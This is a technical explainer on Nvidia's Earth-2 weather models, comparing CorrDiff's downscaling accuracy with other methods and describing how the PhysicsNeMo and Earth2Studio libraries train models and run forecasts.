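The remedy almost doubled the spread-skill ratio and lowered the CRPS by 10% without changing the type of regression network. A stronger network improved both further. Another variant, which gives the diffusion model an estimate of the uncertainty, reached a ratio of 0.87, but its average forecast was slightly less accurate than CorrDiff's.

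CorrDiff had the highest (worst) CRPS of the seven ensemble methods in the main comparison, which included direct diffusion, a method it had beaten in Taiwan. The comparison used stratospheric winds, which are smooth and far from the ground, so this ranking may not apply to rain or surface wind. In a controlled test on simulated turbulence, Kim and colleagues distorted the coarse input by increasing amounts. CorrDiff's errors grew and its spread-skill ratio fell as the distortion increased. The remedy improved the ratio at every level of distortion, but reduced the error only when the input was distorted.

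Fotiadis and colleagues also tested their fix, which adapts the amount of noise, on a smaller version of the Taiwan task with maps of 112 × 112 points. Compared with a fixed amount of noise, the fix raised the ratio for radar from 0.44 to 0.72 and lowered the CRPS from 1.88 to 1.66. For temperature, the ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.47.

Larsson and colleagues found that running CorrDiff with more denoising steps slightly reduced the error of the ensemble average but also reduced the ensemble's spread. Users who change the number of steps to save time should therefore check the spread again.

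An ensemble that is too narrow can still show where a forecast is least reliable. *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* divides the grid points of one map into four groups by how much 20 CorrDiff samples differed. For every variable, the regression network's errors were largest where the samples differed most. A forecaster could use the pattern of these differences and correct their size against past weather.

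### When simpler methods win

In the same Chinese study, regression alone had smaller errors than CorrDiff on every variable. The researchers trained several models on data from 2019 to 2022 to turn ERA5 into 3 km maps of China, then tested them on 984 time points from four months of 2023. The table shows mean absolute errors for their most accurate pair of models.

| Variable | Interpolated ERA5 | Regression | One CorrDiff sample |
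|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m (K) | 2.04 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| Eastward wind at 10 m (m/s) | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Eastward wind at 500 hPa (m/s) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.06 |

At 500 hPa, a CorrDiff sample was even less accurate than simple interpolation. The researchers suggest that CorrDiff fell further behind regression than it had in Taiwan because their maps were much larger. A simpler explanation is that they scored single samples, while Mardani and colleagues scored the average of 32. Even a perfect sample differs from the truth by more than the mean does, because the sample and the truth each contain their own random detail. If that detail follows a bell curve, the sample's error is √2 ≈ 1.4 times the mean's. For the wind at 10 m, the ratio in the table is 1.4.

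The CRPS gives a fairer comparison. On 24 maps from 2023, CorrDiff's CRPS was about 25% below the regression network's error for surface wind and temperature, but above it for the height of the 925 hPa surface, so the diffusion step does not help every variable.

In the European study, Larsson and colleagues found that the average of CorrDiff's samples predicted temperature less accurately than regression alone. They converted climate simulations from a grid of about 110 km to one of about 12 km, using the same kind of network and the same training budget for each method. In the test years, 2010 to 2014, the average of 20 CorrDiff samples had a root-mean-square temperature error of 1.84 K, compared with 1.60 K for regression. More samples would probably not have closed the gap. In 2009, the year used for development, the error was still 2.10 K with 100 samples, compared with 1.87 K for regression.

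Larsson and colleagues also tested a stochastic interpolant, a one-stage generative method that starts from the coarse map instead of pure noise and gradually turns it into a fine one. Its CRPS for temperature was 0.79, better than CorrDiff's 0.93. For precipitation the two methods performed almost equally well, and CorrDiff's spread was more realistic. Direct diffusion was clearly the weakest generative method and left visible noise in its maps, which agrees with the Taiwan results. CorrDiff's two-stage design improved on ordinary diffusion in this test, but a single network can do as well or better.

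CorrDiff's worst result was on ocean data. Srivastava, Sarmad and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution of Adriatic Sea Oceanographic Fields*, retrained it to refine maps of the Adriatic from about 8 km to 4.5 km. They trained on data from 2011 to 2020, tested on all 365 days of 2009, and compared CorrDiff with interpolation and their own diffusion model, OcDiffSR. The values are root-mean-square errors.

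| Variable | Interpolation | CorrDiff | OcDiffSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature (°C) | 2.15 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Surface salinity (practical salinity units) | 4.40 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Eastward current (m/s) | 0.057 | 0.208 | 0.044 |
| Northward current (m/s) | 0.059 | 0.121 | 0.046 |

CorrDiff's error for the eastward current was more than three times that of interpolation, but its currents correlated better with the true pattern (0.58 against 0.32 for interpolation). It seems to have put many currents in roughly the right places but made them far too strong or shifted all their values by some amount.

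This test is weak evidence of how well CorrDiff could do in the ocean after proper tuning, because Srivastava and colleagues kept the published training settings, which Nvidia had chosen for the atmosphere, and didn't search for better ones. The interpolation results are also suspect, because an average salinity error of more than 4 units is implausibly large in a sea where salinity is mostly near 38. The researchers had filled land points with zeros, and interpolation may have mixed those zeros into the coastal water. The study does show that CorrDiff can fail badly on a new kind of data when developers leave its settings unchanged.

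### From reanalysis to forecasts

The Taiwan test measured how well CorrDiff adds detail when the coarse input is nearly right. A forecast for several days ahead may misplace a front by 200 km, and CorrDiff will then add convincing detail in the wrong place. Mardani and colleagues list downscaling medium-range forecasts as future work, because the errors in the input would change with lead time.

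In *Apeliotes*, Frastali, Paudel and colleagues (2026) compared CorrDiff's accuracy with ERA5 as input and with forecasts as input. They trained CorrDiff for part of the eastern United States, with ERA5 as the input and a 4 km physics-based simulation as the target. They used 2007 to 2013 for training and 2014 to 2015 for testing, with 32 samples per map. They then replaced ERA5 with forecasts up to a day ahead from Aurora, a global AI model, without changing CorrDiff.

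| | ERA5 input | Aurora forecast input |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, wind speed at 10 m | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| CRPS, temperature at 2 m | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| Correlation, wind speed at 10 m | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Average relative error in the wind profile near the ground | under 3% | 9.4% |

With Aurora's forecasts as input, the CRPS rose by about 80% for both wind and temperature, even though the forecasts reached only one day ahead. Part of the increase reflects Aurora's forecast errors. Another part may come from consistent differences between Aurora's fields and ERA5's, which CorrDiff had never seen in training. The winds downscaled from Aurora, for instance, were too weak on average. The abstract of *Apeliotes* reports the wind-profile error of less than 3% alongside scores for Aurora input, but that error applies only to reanalysis input.

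Forecast errors also make the spread problem worse. When all 32 samples start from the same coarse forecast, they differ only in local detail. If that forecast puts a front in the wrong place, all the samples do too. To represent uncertainty in the coarse forecast, a user has to run CorrDiff on many members of a global ensemble, such as one from FourCastNet 3, and combine the results.

In the broadest of these forecast tests, the Chinese researchers downscaled 72-hour forecasts from CMA-GFS, China's physics-based global model, and from SFF, an AI model based on the same spherical method as FourCastNet 2. They compared the results with CMA-MESO, the physics-based 3 km model that China's weather service runs. For most variables the downscaled forecasts had smaller mean absolute errors than CMA-MESO. The regression network again did better than CorrDiff on this measure.

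That result is encouraging for a service without a fine-scale model, but the test was small and favoured the AI models. It covered seven starting times in 2023, three of them chosen because of typhoons. The researchers scored every forecast against the 3 km reanalysis that the downscaling models were trained to reproduce. They also found that the accuracy of the downscaled forecast depended mostly on the accuracy of the global one. A service may therefore gain more from a better global forecast than from a better downscaling model.

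Forecasts of Typhoon Khanun, from July and August 2023, show why a small average error can mislead. At one time in the forecast, CMA-MESO's wind speeds had an average error of 5.24 m/s, compared with 2.18 m/s for regression applied to SFF. SFF had put the storm's centre closer to the right position, but its downscaled wind map was heavily blurred. CMA-MESO produced a more realistic typhoon in a worse position, which added to its error both where it wrongly predicted strong winds and where it missed the real ones.

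The researchers judged rain forecasts for the same typhoon by the fractions skill score, which compares how much of each neighbourhood has strong radar echoes, so a slightly misplaced shower still counts in a forecast's favour. CMA-MESO scored best for the first nine hours. CorrDiff, working from the CMA-GFS forecast, could beat it between 12 and 36 hours. After that, all the models became much worse. CorrDiff and the regression network did about equally well on weak echoes, but CorrDiff was far better on strong ones because the regression network produced hardly any. This result covers only one storm and one starting time, but it supports the finding from Taiwan that the diffusion step matters most for heavy rain, this time with a real forecast as input.

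None of these forecast tests used FourCastNet 3 or Atlas as the global model, so they give only a rough idea of how much accuracy CorrDiff may lose in a complete Earth-2 forecast.

### The Israeli service's report

The Israel Meteorological Service, which uses CorrDiff in its operations, has reported that its CorrDiff model gave the best forecast of six-hour rainfall in a check after one storm. This suggests that the model can compete in a working forecast office, but it is weak evidence that CorrDiff is generally the best model there. If a service compares five equally good models, each will come first in about one storm in five by chance. A check made after a storm also leaves out days when a model predicted heavy rain and none fell.

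The service does not appear to have published scores for a longer period. A convincing test would cover at least one full rainy season, including the dry days, and compare every model with rain gauges at the same lead times. It would also measure how often heavy rain fell when CorrDiff forecast a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of it, since these probabilities were the least reliable part of the forecast in other tests.

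## What does PhysicsNeMo do?

PhysicsNeMo is the Python library that Nvidia uses to train CorrDiff, StormCast, StormScope and HealDA. It extends PyTorch, which supplies the basic operations of neural networks and computes how to adjust their weights. PhysicsNeMo adds network designs, data loaders, diffusion tools, ways to divide training among many GPUs, and worked examples. Engineers also use it to model car aerodynamics, crash tests and floods.

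In 2022, when Nvidia still called the library Modulus, many of its features were for physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a given equation as well as to fit data. Nvidia added the first FourCastNet in July 2022, CorrDiff in January 2024 and StormCast in December 2024, according to its release notes. The first package under the name PhysicsNeMo came out on 18 March 2025, according to piwheels' *nvidia-physicsnemo* (2025). Developers can add an equation to a model's loss, but the library does not make models obey the laws of physics, and CorrDiff and StormCast learn from data alone.

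### What it adds to PyTorch

| Part | Contents | Use in Earth-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ready-made network designs | CorrDiff's U-Nets, StormScope's transformer |
| Datapipes | Loaders for large scientific data sets | Reading weather data during training |
| Diffusion | Noise schedules, losses, samplers, tools for patches | Building and running diffusion models |
| Distributed | Tools for training on several GPUs | Splitting StormScope's maps |
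| Examples | Complete training programs (the recipes) | CorrDiff, StormCast, StormScope, HealDA |

The installable package leaves out the recipes to save space, so Nvidia advises users to copy the one they need from the project's GitHub page and change it. FourCastNet 3's training code is in Makani instead, and Nvidia's release notes list no recipe for Atlas.

PhysicsNeMo also has its own checkpoint format. A plain PyTorch checkpoint usually contains only the weights, so the user needs the right code and settings to rebuild the network before loading them. A PhysicsNeMo file also stores those settings and a version number.

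The diffusion tools divide a model into replaceable components. One sets the noise levels, another is the network, a third computes the loss and a fourth removes the noise. A developer can switch from a second-order sampler to Euler steps by changing one setting. By Nvidia's count, both training and ordinary sampling take 41% fewer lines of code this way than in plain PyTorch.

An optional component called guidance steers a trained model's output towards observations. At each denoising step, the program compares the current estimate with the observations and adjusts the estimate to match them more closely. The user supplies the observations, their locations and their expected error, and does not have to retrain the model. An example in Earth2Studio uses readings from scattered weather stations to correct a StormCast forecast.

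### Sharing the work among GPUs

Data parallelism is the simplest way to train on several GPUs. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the network and processes different weather maps. The GPUs then average their gradients, the numbers that determine how much to change each weight, so all copies stay identical.

By default, StormCast trains on a batch of 64 samples per weight update, or eight per GPU on eight GPUs. If only two fit in a GPU's memory at once, it can process four groups of two and add up the gradients before the update. Nvidia's *StormCast* guide says the recipe does this automatically once the user sets a smaller batch size per GPU. Training takes longer, but each update still uses 64 samples.

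This approach fails when even a single map is too large. Language models often exceed a GPU's memory because they have so many weights. Nvidia's *PhysicsNeMo Distributed* notes that scientific models typically have fewer than a billion weights. They usually run out of memory, as with FourCastNet 3, because of their activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps during training.

Adams, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *ShardTensor*, explain this with a simple layer:

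z = Wx + b

Here x is the input, W holds the weights and b is a learned offset. To improve W, the program needs the gradient of the loss L:

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂z) · xᵀ

The gradient depends on x, so the program has to keep x until it has worked back from the loss to this layer. W is the same size on any grid, but x has values for every grid point. In their example, the weights of a 20-layer network with 1,024 channels per layer take up about 80 MB. Its activations take up about 5 GB on a 256 × 256 grid and 1,300 GB on a 256 × 256 × 256 grid. Running a trained model takes much less memory, because the program can discard most intermediate results as it goes.

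Training on even one of StormScope's 3 km maps of the United States takes more than the 80 GB or so of memory on a typical data-centre GPU, according to Pathak and colleagues. They therefore used domain parallelism, which divides each map among GPUs. For example, one GPU can process the upper half and another the lower half, using the same network weights.

The GPUs have to exchange data where the halves meet. For example, a filter that adds each value to its immediate neighbours should turn the row 1, 2, 3, 4 into 3, 6, 9, 7. If one GPU filters 1 and 2 while another filters 3 and 4, the combined output is 3, 3, 7, 7. The two middle values are wrong because each GPU is missing a neighbouring value held by the other. If the GPUs first exchange the 2 and the 3, they can compute 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

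Programmers call this a halo exchange. Nvidia's *Domain Parallelism and Shard Tensor* demonstrates it on a 1,024 × 1,024 image cut in half. With a filter three pixels wide, only the two rows beside the cut are computed incorrectly, and exchanging one row in each direction corrects them.

PhysicsNeMo's ShardTensor tool handles these exchanges automatically for the layer types it supports, when the network makes a prediction and when the program computes gradients. StormScope suits this method because its network combines each point only with those nearby. Pathak and colleagues report that most of its operations need no communication between GPUs, and that they had to change only the training loop. CREDIT, a separate project outside Nvidia for training weather models, has its own domain-parallel tools "inspired by" ShardTensor.

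Domain parallelism adds time because GPUs may have to exchange data at many layers. In Nvidia's test of a single attention layer, eight GPUs came within 5% of the ideal speed-up on large inputs, but a full model contains many small operations that scale less well. Adams and colleagues advise using domain parallelism for training only when a single example does not fit on one GPU. It can be combined with data parallelism, as in the training of FourCastNet 3.

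CorrDiff's patches solve the same memory problem on a single GPU, but the diffusion network never processes the whole map at once. Domain parallelism makes that possible but requires a second GPU.

### How Nvidia sped up CorrDiff's training

The original training program for the US version of CorrDiff took 1,578 ms per patch on an H100. About three-quarters of that time, 1,204 ms, was spent running the regression network, which was already trained, on the whole country. The diffusion network took 155 ms to process one patch, and the gradients took 219 ms. Nvidia reports the speed-up after each change, so the times for the intermediate steps can be calculated.

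| Change | Speed-up so far | Time per patch | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1 | 1,578 ms | – |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | 2.03 | 777 ms | 2.0× |
| One regression output for 16 patches | 12.33 | 128 ms | 6.1× |
| Better memory layout | 16.71 | 94 ms | 1.4× |
| Fused operations | 19.74 | 80 ms | 1.2× |
| Compilation | 25.51 | 61.9 ms | 1.3× |
| B200 GPU and software tuned for it | 53.86 | 29.3 ms | 2.1× |

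**Lower-precision arithmetic.** The new program does much of its arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers about the same range of values as the 32-bit format but with fewer digits. The GPU has half as much data to move and can multiply the shorter numbers faster. Operations that need more precision stay in 32 bits.

For each patch used to train the diffusion network, the original program ran the regression network over the whole country, cut out that patch and discarded the rest. The new program keeps the regression output and takes 16 patches from it before moving on to another map.

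**Memory layout and fused operations.** A GPU can store a map one channel at a time, or keep all the channels for each grid point together. PyTorch uses the first layout by default, but Nvidia's convolution routines work best with the second, so the original program kept rearranging the data. PyTorch's routine for group normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network, did not support the second layout, so Nvidia replaced it with one from Apex, its own add-on library for PyTorch. Nvidia then fused this step with the one that follows, so the GPU reads and writes the data once instead of twice. It also extended the fused routine to layers that Apex had not supported.

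**Compilation.** PyTorch's compiler combines many of the remaining small operations into larger GPU programs. This further reduces reads from and writes to memory, as well as the time the GPU spends waiting for Python.

The advertised speed-up of more than 50 times compares the new program on a B200 with the old one on an H100. When both run on an H100, the speed-up is 25.5 times. Nvidia's release notes for June 2025 give a figure of 25.

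Reusing the regression network's output across patches gave the largest single speedup, and would have done so in whatever order Nvidia made the changes. In the final H100 version, the regression network takes 10.6 ms per patch. Without reuse, it would take about 16 times as long, or 170 ms, and the total would rise from 61.9 ms to about 221 ms. Reuse therefore makes the finished program about 3.6 times faster, and the other H100 changes together make it about 7 times faster. Developers who train on whole maps, as in the original Taiwan model, have no patches to share a regression output, so they should expect a speedup closer to 7 times.

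Nvidia measured the time per patch, not the time needed to reach a given accuracy. Sixteen patches from the same hour are more alike than 16 from different hours, so the network may learn less from each one. Total training time could therefore fall by less than a factor of 25. Nvidia gives no scores comparing models trained with and without reuse.

A newer test suggests how much the software optimisations help someone who starts from ordinary PyTorch code. Nvidia trained a diffusion U-Net about the size of CorrDiff's on 512 × 512 maps, using four GB200 GPUs. With all optimisations on, PhysicsNeMo was 1.4 times as fast as the plain PyTorch version. Much of CorrDiff's 25-fold gain came from fixing inefficiencies in its original program.

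Nvidia estimates that the optimised training program reaches 63% of the H100's attainable speed, so further tuning of this kind could make it at most about 1.6 times faster. Larger gains would require reducing the amount of computation.

Reuse and compilation became available in version 1.1.0, released on 10 June 2025, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. The faster settings are options in the recipe's configuration file, so users should check that they are on before estimating training time.

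### Faster sampling

Lower precision, fused operations and compilation also speed up a trained CorrDiff. Nvidia made two further changes for inference. The first reduces the computation needed to merge patches. The number of patches that cover each point never changes, so the new program computes it once instead of at every noise level. It also compiles the code that cuts and merges the patches.

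Nvidia credits this change with a 7.86-fold speed-up, but the cutting and merging originally took only 27.1% of the running time. Removing them would make the program 1.4 times faster, so Nvidia's figure must include the optimisations carried over from training.

The second change is the 12-step Euler sampler, which needs about a third as many passes through the network and gives a further 2.8x speedup. The total speedup is 21.9x on an H100 and 54.9x on a B200, but the larger figure again includes the gain from newer hardware.

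Distillation could reduce the number of passes to one. Developers train a second network, the student, to produce from noise in one step the result that the original model reaches in many. Nvidia's *Accelerating Diffusion Models with an Open, Plug-and-Play Offering* presents FastGen, an open library for distillation, and reports that a one-step CorrDiff ran 23 times faster with the same skill and spread.

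This gain overlaps with the previous one. Going from 12 passes to one could make sampling at most about 12 times faster, so Nvidia probably compared the student with the original 35-pass sampler. In that case, the student would be about eight times faster than the 12-pass version. A student that matches CorrDiff's spread is also equally overconfident.

Nvidia does not appear to have released a distillation recipe for CorrDiff. PhysicsNeMo developer jialusui1102 (2026) submitted one for review by March, with settings for the Taiwan model, the US model and a small practice version. The proposal was still open in late May, and the release notes up to August do not list it. FastGen is available, but users have to connect it to CorrDiff themselves until the recipe is released.

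### What changed in 2026

Nvidia labels PhysicsNeMo's releases by year and month as well as by version number, so the newest in its release notes, 2.2.0, is also 26.08. The year's three main releases brought these changes for Earth-2:

| Release | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| March (26.03) | 2.0.0 | Reorganised library, a dedicated diffusion module, a StormScope training recipe |
| May (26.05) | 2.1.0 | New tools for training and sampling in patches, an experimental HealDA recipe |
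| August (26.08) | 2.2.0 | Domain parallelism in the StormCast recipe, experimental LoRA fine-tuning, an experimental weather model called Strata |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes less memory than retraining the whole network. Nvidia has added it as a general tool, but the August notes do not mention a weather recipe that uses it.

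Before the August release, ShardTensor required FSDP, a PyTorch system that also divides the weights among the GPUs. It now works with PyTorch's simpler data-parallel tool too, and developers can compile whole models that use ShardTensor.

PhysicsNeMo 2.0.0 moved many parts of the library, so programs written for earlier versions may need changes to run. Anyone who copied a recipe before March 2026 can either keep running it with the older version or update it using Nvidia's migration guide.

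## How does Earth2Studio run a forecast from data to output?

Earth2Studio is Nvidia's Python library for running trained weather models. A checkpoint is only a file of weights, so a forecaster also needs to download a starting state, put its fields in the right order, run the network step by step and save the results. In *Earth2Studio*, Robinson (2026) calls moving from a single checkpoint to a complete forecasting system a key bottleneck for AI forecasting. The library divides the job into interchangeable parts, so a user can replace the model or data source without rewriting the rest.

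### The parts and their shared names

| Part | Job | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Downloads weather fields for a given time | GFS (the American global model), ECMWF's analyses, ERA5 |
| Prognostic model | Steps the weather forward in time | FourCastNet 3, Atlas, StormCast |
| Diagnostic model | Computes other fields for the same moment | CorrDiff, cyclone trackers, a formula for relative humidity |
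| Perturbation | Alters the starting state slightly for each ensemble member | Random noise, bred vectors |
| Output backend | Stores the results | Zarr or NetCDF files, computer memory |
| Statistic | Scores the results | CRPS, spread-skill ratio |

A prognostic model takes the weather at noon and predicts the weather at a later time, while a diagnostic model uses the same input to produce other information about the weather at noon. Diagnostic models range from a formula for wind speed to a large generative network such as CorrDiff.

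All parts of Earth2Studio use the same names for weather variables. For example, temperature at 2 m is `t2m`, eastward wind at 10 m is `u10m` and geopotential at 500 hPa is `z500`. Each data source has a table that translates these names into the archive's own labels.

Earth2Studio passes data between its parts as a block of numbers with a list of coordinates. The coordinates give the meaning of each dimension, such as start time, lead time (the time since the start), variable, latitude and longitude. According to Nvidia's user guide, every model must have two functions: `input_coords()`, which returns the coordinates of the data the model needs, and `output_coords()`, which returns the coordinates of its result. For FourCastNet 3, the input coordinates list 72 variables at a lead time of zero. A model that starts from two states, such as Atlas, lists two lead times, and the program fetches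 the data for both.

Two parts can use the same name for a field but measure it in different units. The release notes copied by Ecosyste.ms include several corrections of this kind. Version 0.8.0 corrected the rainfall input of FuXi, a Chinese global model, to millimetres, and version 0.12.0 changed rainfall from two American data sources to metres. An error of a factor of 1,000 is easy to miss because the program still runs. Anyone who connects a new pair of parts should check typical values of each field before trusting the result.

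### A FourCastNet 3 forecast in four lines

After the lines that import the parts, a ten-day forecast modelled on Nvidia's quick-start code takes four lines:

```python
model = FCN3.load_model(FCN3.load_default_package())
source = GFS()
output = ZarrBackend("ten_days.zarr")
deterministic(["2026-12-01T00:00:00"], 40, model, source, output)
```

The first line downloads the checkpoint and rebuilds the network with its trained weights. According to Nvidia's *earth2studio.models.px.FCN3*, the model needs a GPU with at least 60 GB of memory. The second line selects GFS as the source of the starting state but downloads nothing yet. The third line creates a store in Zarr, a format that splits large arrays into pieces so that programs can read one part without loading the whole.

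The last line gives the starting time and the number of six-hour steps, and runs the forecast:

1. The program calls the model's `input_coords()` to find out which fields it needs.
2. It downloads those fields from GFS for midnight on 1 December and arranges them on the model's grid.
3. It reserves space in the Zarr store for every variable and lead time.
4. It creates an iterator, a Python object that returns one state each time the program asks for the next.
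5. It writes each state to the store and stops after step 40.

Nvidia's *Prognostic Models* guide specifies that an iterator returns the starting state first, as step 0, so the finished store contains 41 states. This matters when comparing two forecasts, because the six-hour forecast is the second entry, not the first.

To make an ensemble, the user calls `ensemble` instead of `deterministic` and specifies the number of members and a perturbation. FourCastNet 3 generates its own noise, so Nvidia's example uses a perturbation called `Zero`, which leaves the starting state unchanged. The noise comes from a random-number generator with a default seed of 333. A user who splits a large ensemble into several runs should give each a different seed, because runs with the same seed and starting state may produce duplicate members.

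The example also saves only five of the 72 variables, which is enough for maps of surface weather but too few for CorrDiff. A user who might want local detail later has to save more. The Taiwan model needs 12 variables at 36 × 36 points, or 15,552 numbers per step, compared with about 75 million for the complete state.

Since June 2026, users have also been able to have an AI coding agent write the code. Nvidia offers sets of instructions, called skills, that guide these agents through installing Earth2Studio, choosing a model, fetching data and running a first forecast.

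### Chaining FourCastNet 3 to CorrDiff

CorrDiff can process each state as soon as FourCastNet 3 produces it. The central loop, adapted from Nvidia's *Ensemble Forecasting with Downscaling*, is short:

```python
for step, (state, coords) in enumerate(model.create_iterator(start, start_coords)):
    coarse, coarse_coords = map_coords(state, coords, corrdiff.input_coords())
    fine, fine_coords = corrdiff(coarse, coarse_coords)
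    output.write(*split_coords(fine, fine_coords))
    if step == 40:
        break
```

At each step, `map_coords` selects the variables and grid points that CorrDiff needs. CorrDiff then produces the detailed maps, and the program stores them. The maps do not go back into FourCastNet 3, which continues from its own global state, so neither CorrDiff's errors nor its improvements, such as a better picture of a typhoon, affect the next step of the global forecast.

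Nvidia's example uses a FourCastNet 2 checkpoint as the global model and covers typhoon Doksuri, starting at 12:00 UTC on 26 July 2023. It runs two ensemble members for four steps and draws three CorrDiff samples per state. Because CorrDiff also processes the starting state, this gives 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 sets of maps. Nvidia designed the code to work with other prognostic models. To use FourCastNet 3, a user loads it in place of FourCastNet 2 and replaces the example's perturbation with `Zero`. Nvidia does not appear to have published accuracy scores for FourCastNet 3 with CorrDiff.

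All 12 of the Taiwan model's input variables are among FourCastNet 3's 72 outputs. The program selects them by name, so it doesn't matter that the two models order them differently.

Both models use a 0.25° grid, so the program only has to select the area around Taiwan. With a global model on another grid, the user would have to interpolate first. Earth2Studio has a tool for this, but interpolating from a coarser grid can't restore detail that CorrDiff had in its training inputs.

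Neural networks usually work with normalised values, calculated by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If one network uses a mean of 280 K and a standard deviation of 20 K, and another uses 290 K and 5 K, the number 1 stands for 300 K in the first and 295 K in the second. Models in Earth2Studio exchange ordinary physical values so that one model doesn't misread another's. Nvidia's *CorrDiffTaiwan* page shows that the code around the network stores the means and standard deviations for both its inputs and its outputs, so users should not normalise the fields themselves.

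CorrDiff can process the atmospheric state at any moment, but FourCastNet 3 supplies only one state every six hours, which leaves gaps in the rain forecast. CorrDiff's radar output is the strongest echo within one hour, so a forecast with six-hour steps covers only four hours of each day and may miss a thunderstorm between them. Earth2Studio includes a model that interpolates forecasts in time, but interpolated fields can't show a storm that formed and ended between two steps.

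By default, the Taiwan model in Earth2Studio draws one sample with eight Euler steps, which take eight passes through the diffusion network. In the published tests, Mardani and colleagues used 18 second-order steps, which take 35 passes. The default is faster but may change the spread as well as the error. Users who want to reproduce the published scores can choose the second-order method and set the number of steps.

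A run can finish without errors and still produce a poor forecast. Nvidia's *Generative Downscaling* example uses CorrDiff to refine a GFS state during typhoon Koinu in October 2023, but Nvidia warns there that it has not evaluated the model on GFS data or on weather from that year. FourCastNet 3 output may be closer to what CorrDiff was trained on, because FourCastNet 3's developers trained it on ERA5, which was also CorrDiff's input in training. But a FourCastNet 3 forecast still contains errors that ERA5 does not, and CorrDiff's accuracy fell sharply in the eastern United States when researchers replaced ERA5 with forecasts from Aurora.

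### Members or samples?

The user sets both the number of global members and the number of CorrDiff samples from each. Samples from the same member share its large-scale weather, so for a fixed number of detailed maps it is better to use many members with one sample each than a few members with many samples. Suppose the variance between members is 4 and the variance between samples from one member is 3. The variance of the average over *m* members with *s* samples each is

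4/*m* + 3/(*m* × *s*)

With 50 members and one sample each, the variance is 4/50 + 3/50 = 0.14. Ten members with five samples each also give 50 maps, but the variance is 4/10 + 3/50 = 0.46. More samples per member reduce only the second term. They are useful when the global forecasts are already on disk, or when the question is purely local, such as which of two valleys a given storm is likely to hit.

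### Why the US model does not fit as easily

The CorrDiff model for the contiguous United States needs different inputs. Nvidia trained it on forecasts from GEFS, the US weather agency's physics-based ensemble, and on HRRR's 3 km maps. The comparison below uses the input and output lists on Nvidia's model page.

| | Taiwan model | US model |
|---|---|---|
| Weather fields needed | 12 | 37 |
| Fields that FourCastNet 3 predicts | 12 | 29 |
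| Other input | None | Lead time in hours |
| Coarse grid | 36 × 36 points | 129 × 301 points |
| Coarse data used in training | ERA5 | GEFS forecasts, December 2020 to December 2023 |
| Output | Temperature, two wind components, radar reflectivity | Temperature, two wind components, precipitation, and whether it falls as rain, snow, ice pellets or freezing rain |

The grid is no obstacle, since the US model also uses points 0.25° apart. The eight missing fields are surface pressure, relative humidity at 2 m, and relative humidity at six pressure levels. FourCastNet 3 predicts specific humidity instead, which is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Relative humidity compares the pressure of that vapour with the highest pressure possible at the same temperature:

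relative humidity = e / e_s, with e = q · p / (0.622 + 0.378 · q)

Here q is the specific humidity, p the air pressure, e the vapour pressure and e_s the vapour pressure of saturated air. For air at 850 hPa and 15 °C with q = 0.010, e is 8.5 / 0.626 ≈ 13.6 hPa and e_s is about 17.0 hPa, so the relative humidity is about 80%.

Earth2Studio has a diagnostic model for this conversion, and FourCastNet 3 predicts temperature and specific humidity at all six levels. Nvidia's documentation also lists a diagnostic model for surface pressure. The remaining variable is relative humidity at 2 m, which the library can calculate from the dew point. But FourCastNet 3 predicts neither the dew point nor any other measure of humidity at that height, so the user would have to estimate the relative humidity, for example from the humidity at the lowest pressure levels.

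Even with the fields filled in, the US model might not suit FourCastNet 3, because it learned how GEFS forecasts in particular relate to the HRRR maps. It also receives the lead time, because forecasts change in character as they get older. If GEFS tends to be too warm on day five, the model may have learned to cool day-five forecasts. The same correction could add an error to a FourCastNet 3 forecast that isn't too warm. A user should test the combination on past weather or retrain CorrDiff on FourCastNet 3's own forecasts.

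It is simpler to give the US model GEFS forecasts, the input Nvidia trained it to use. Earth2Studio can download them, and the results include precipitation instead of radar reflectivity. This needs no AI global model, but it depends on forecasts that the American weather agency makes on a supercomputer.

### Models from other developers

Earth2Studio also runs GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Aurora from Microsoft, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and both the single and ensemble versions of ECMWF's AIFS. *Rapid prototyping of GPU-accelerated weather applications with NVIDIA Earth2Studio*, by Weissenberger, includes a short program in which changing one name switches between AIFS and Aurora, while the data source, output and forecast command stay the same. This makes it easy to compare several models on the same storms. Each model's developers set its licence, so the terms differ.

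The collection is still growing. In May and June 2026, Nvidia's developers added U-Cast, the model without spherical filters that matched GenCast on a coarser grid, and the second version of the AIFS ensemble. Nvidia's index from spring 2026 included neither GenCast nor WeatherNext 2, the most obvious rivals to FourCastNet 3. To use a model that isn't included, a user can connect it to Earth2Studio by writing mainly the two coordinate functions and an iterator, or run it elsewhere, save its forecast to a file and load that file as a data source for CorrDiff.

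Diagnostic models can also add variables that a global forecast lacks. The library includes networks that estimate precipitation, wind gusts and solar radiation from other fields. FourCastNet 3 doesn't predict rain, but one of the precipitation networks might supply it globally if the user can obtain all the inputs that network needs. The network's errors would add to those in the forecast.

### Recipes for larger jobs

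Each of Nvidia's short examples shows how to use one feature and must finish within ten minutes on one GPU. Recipes cover larger jobs, and each has configuration files, a main program and tests. Each recipe must also use a released version of Earth2Studio. Nvidia's *Recipe Guide* says that recipes are starting points, not finished products. They are still in beta, and Nvidia may move or remove them, so an organisation that depends on one should keep a copy of both the recipe and the Earth2Studio version it uses.

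### Huge ensembles

The recipe for huge ensembles (HENS) reproduces a method that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and elsewhere developed with Nvidia. It uses the FourCastNet 2 design, which has no internal noise, so it always gives the same forecast from the same starting state. The differences between ensemble members therefore come from two sources outside the network.

One source of variation in the ensemble is a set of 29 checkpoints. The researchers trained the same design 29 times, each time from new random weights, so the models make somewhat different errors, which represent uncertainty about the model. The other source is a set of 256 altered starting states for each checkpoint, which represent uncertainty about the current weather. Together they give 29 × 256 = 7,424 members.

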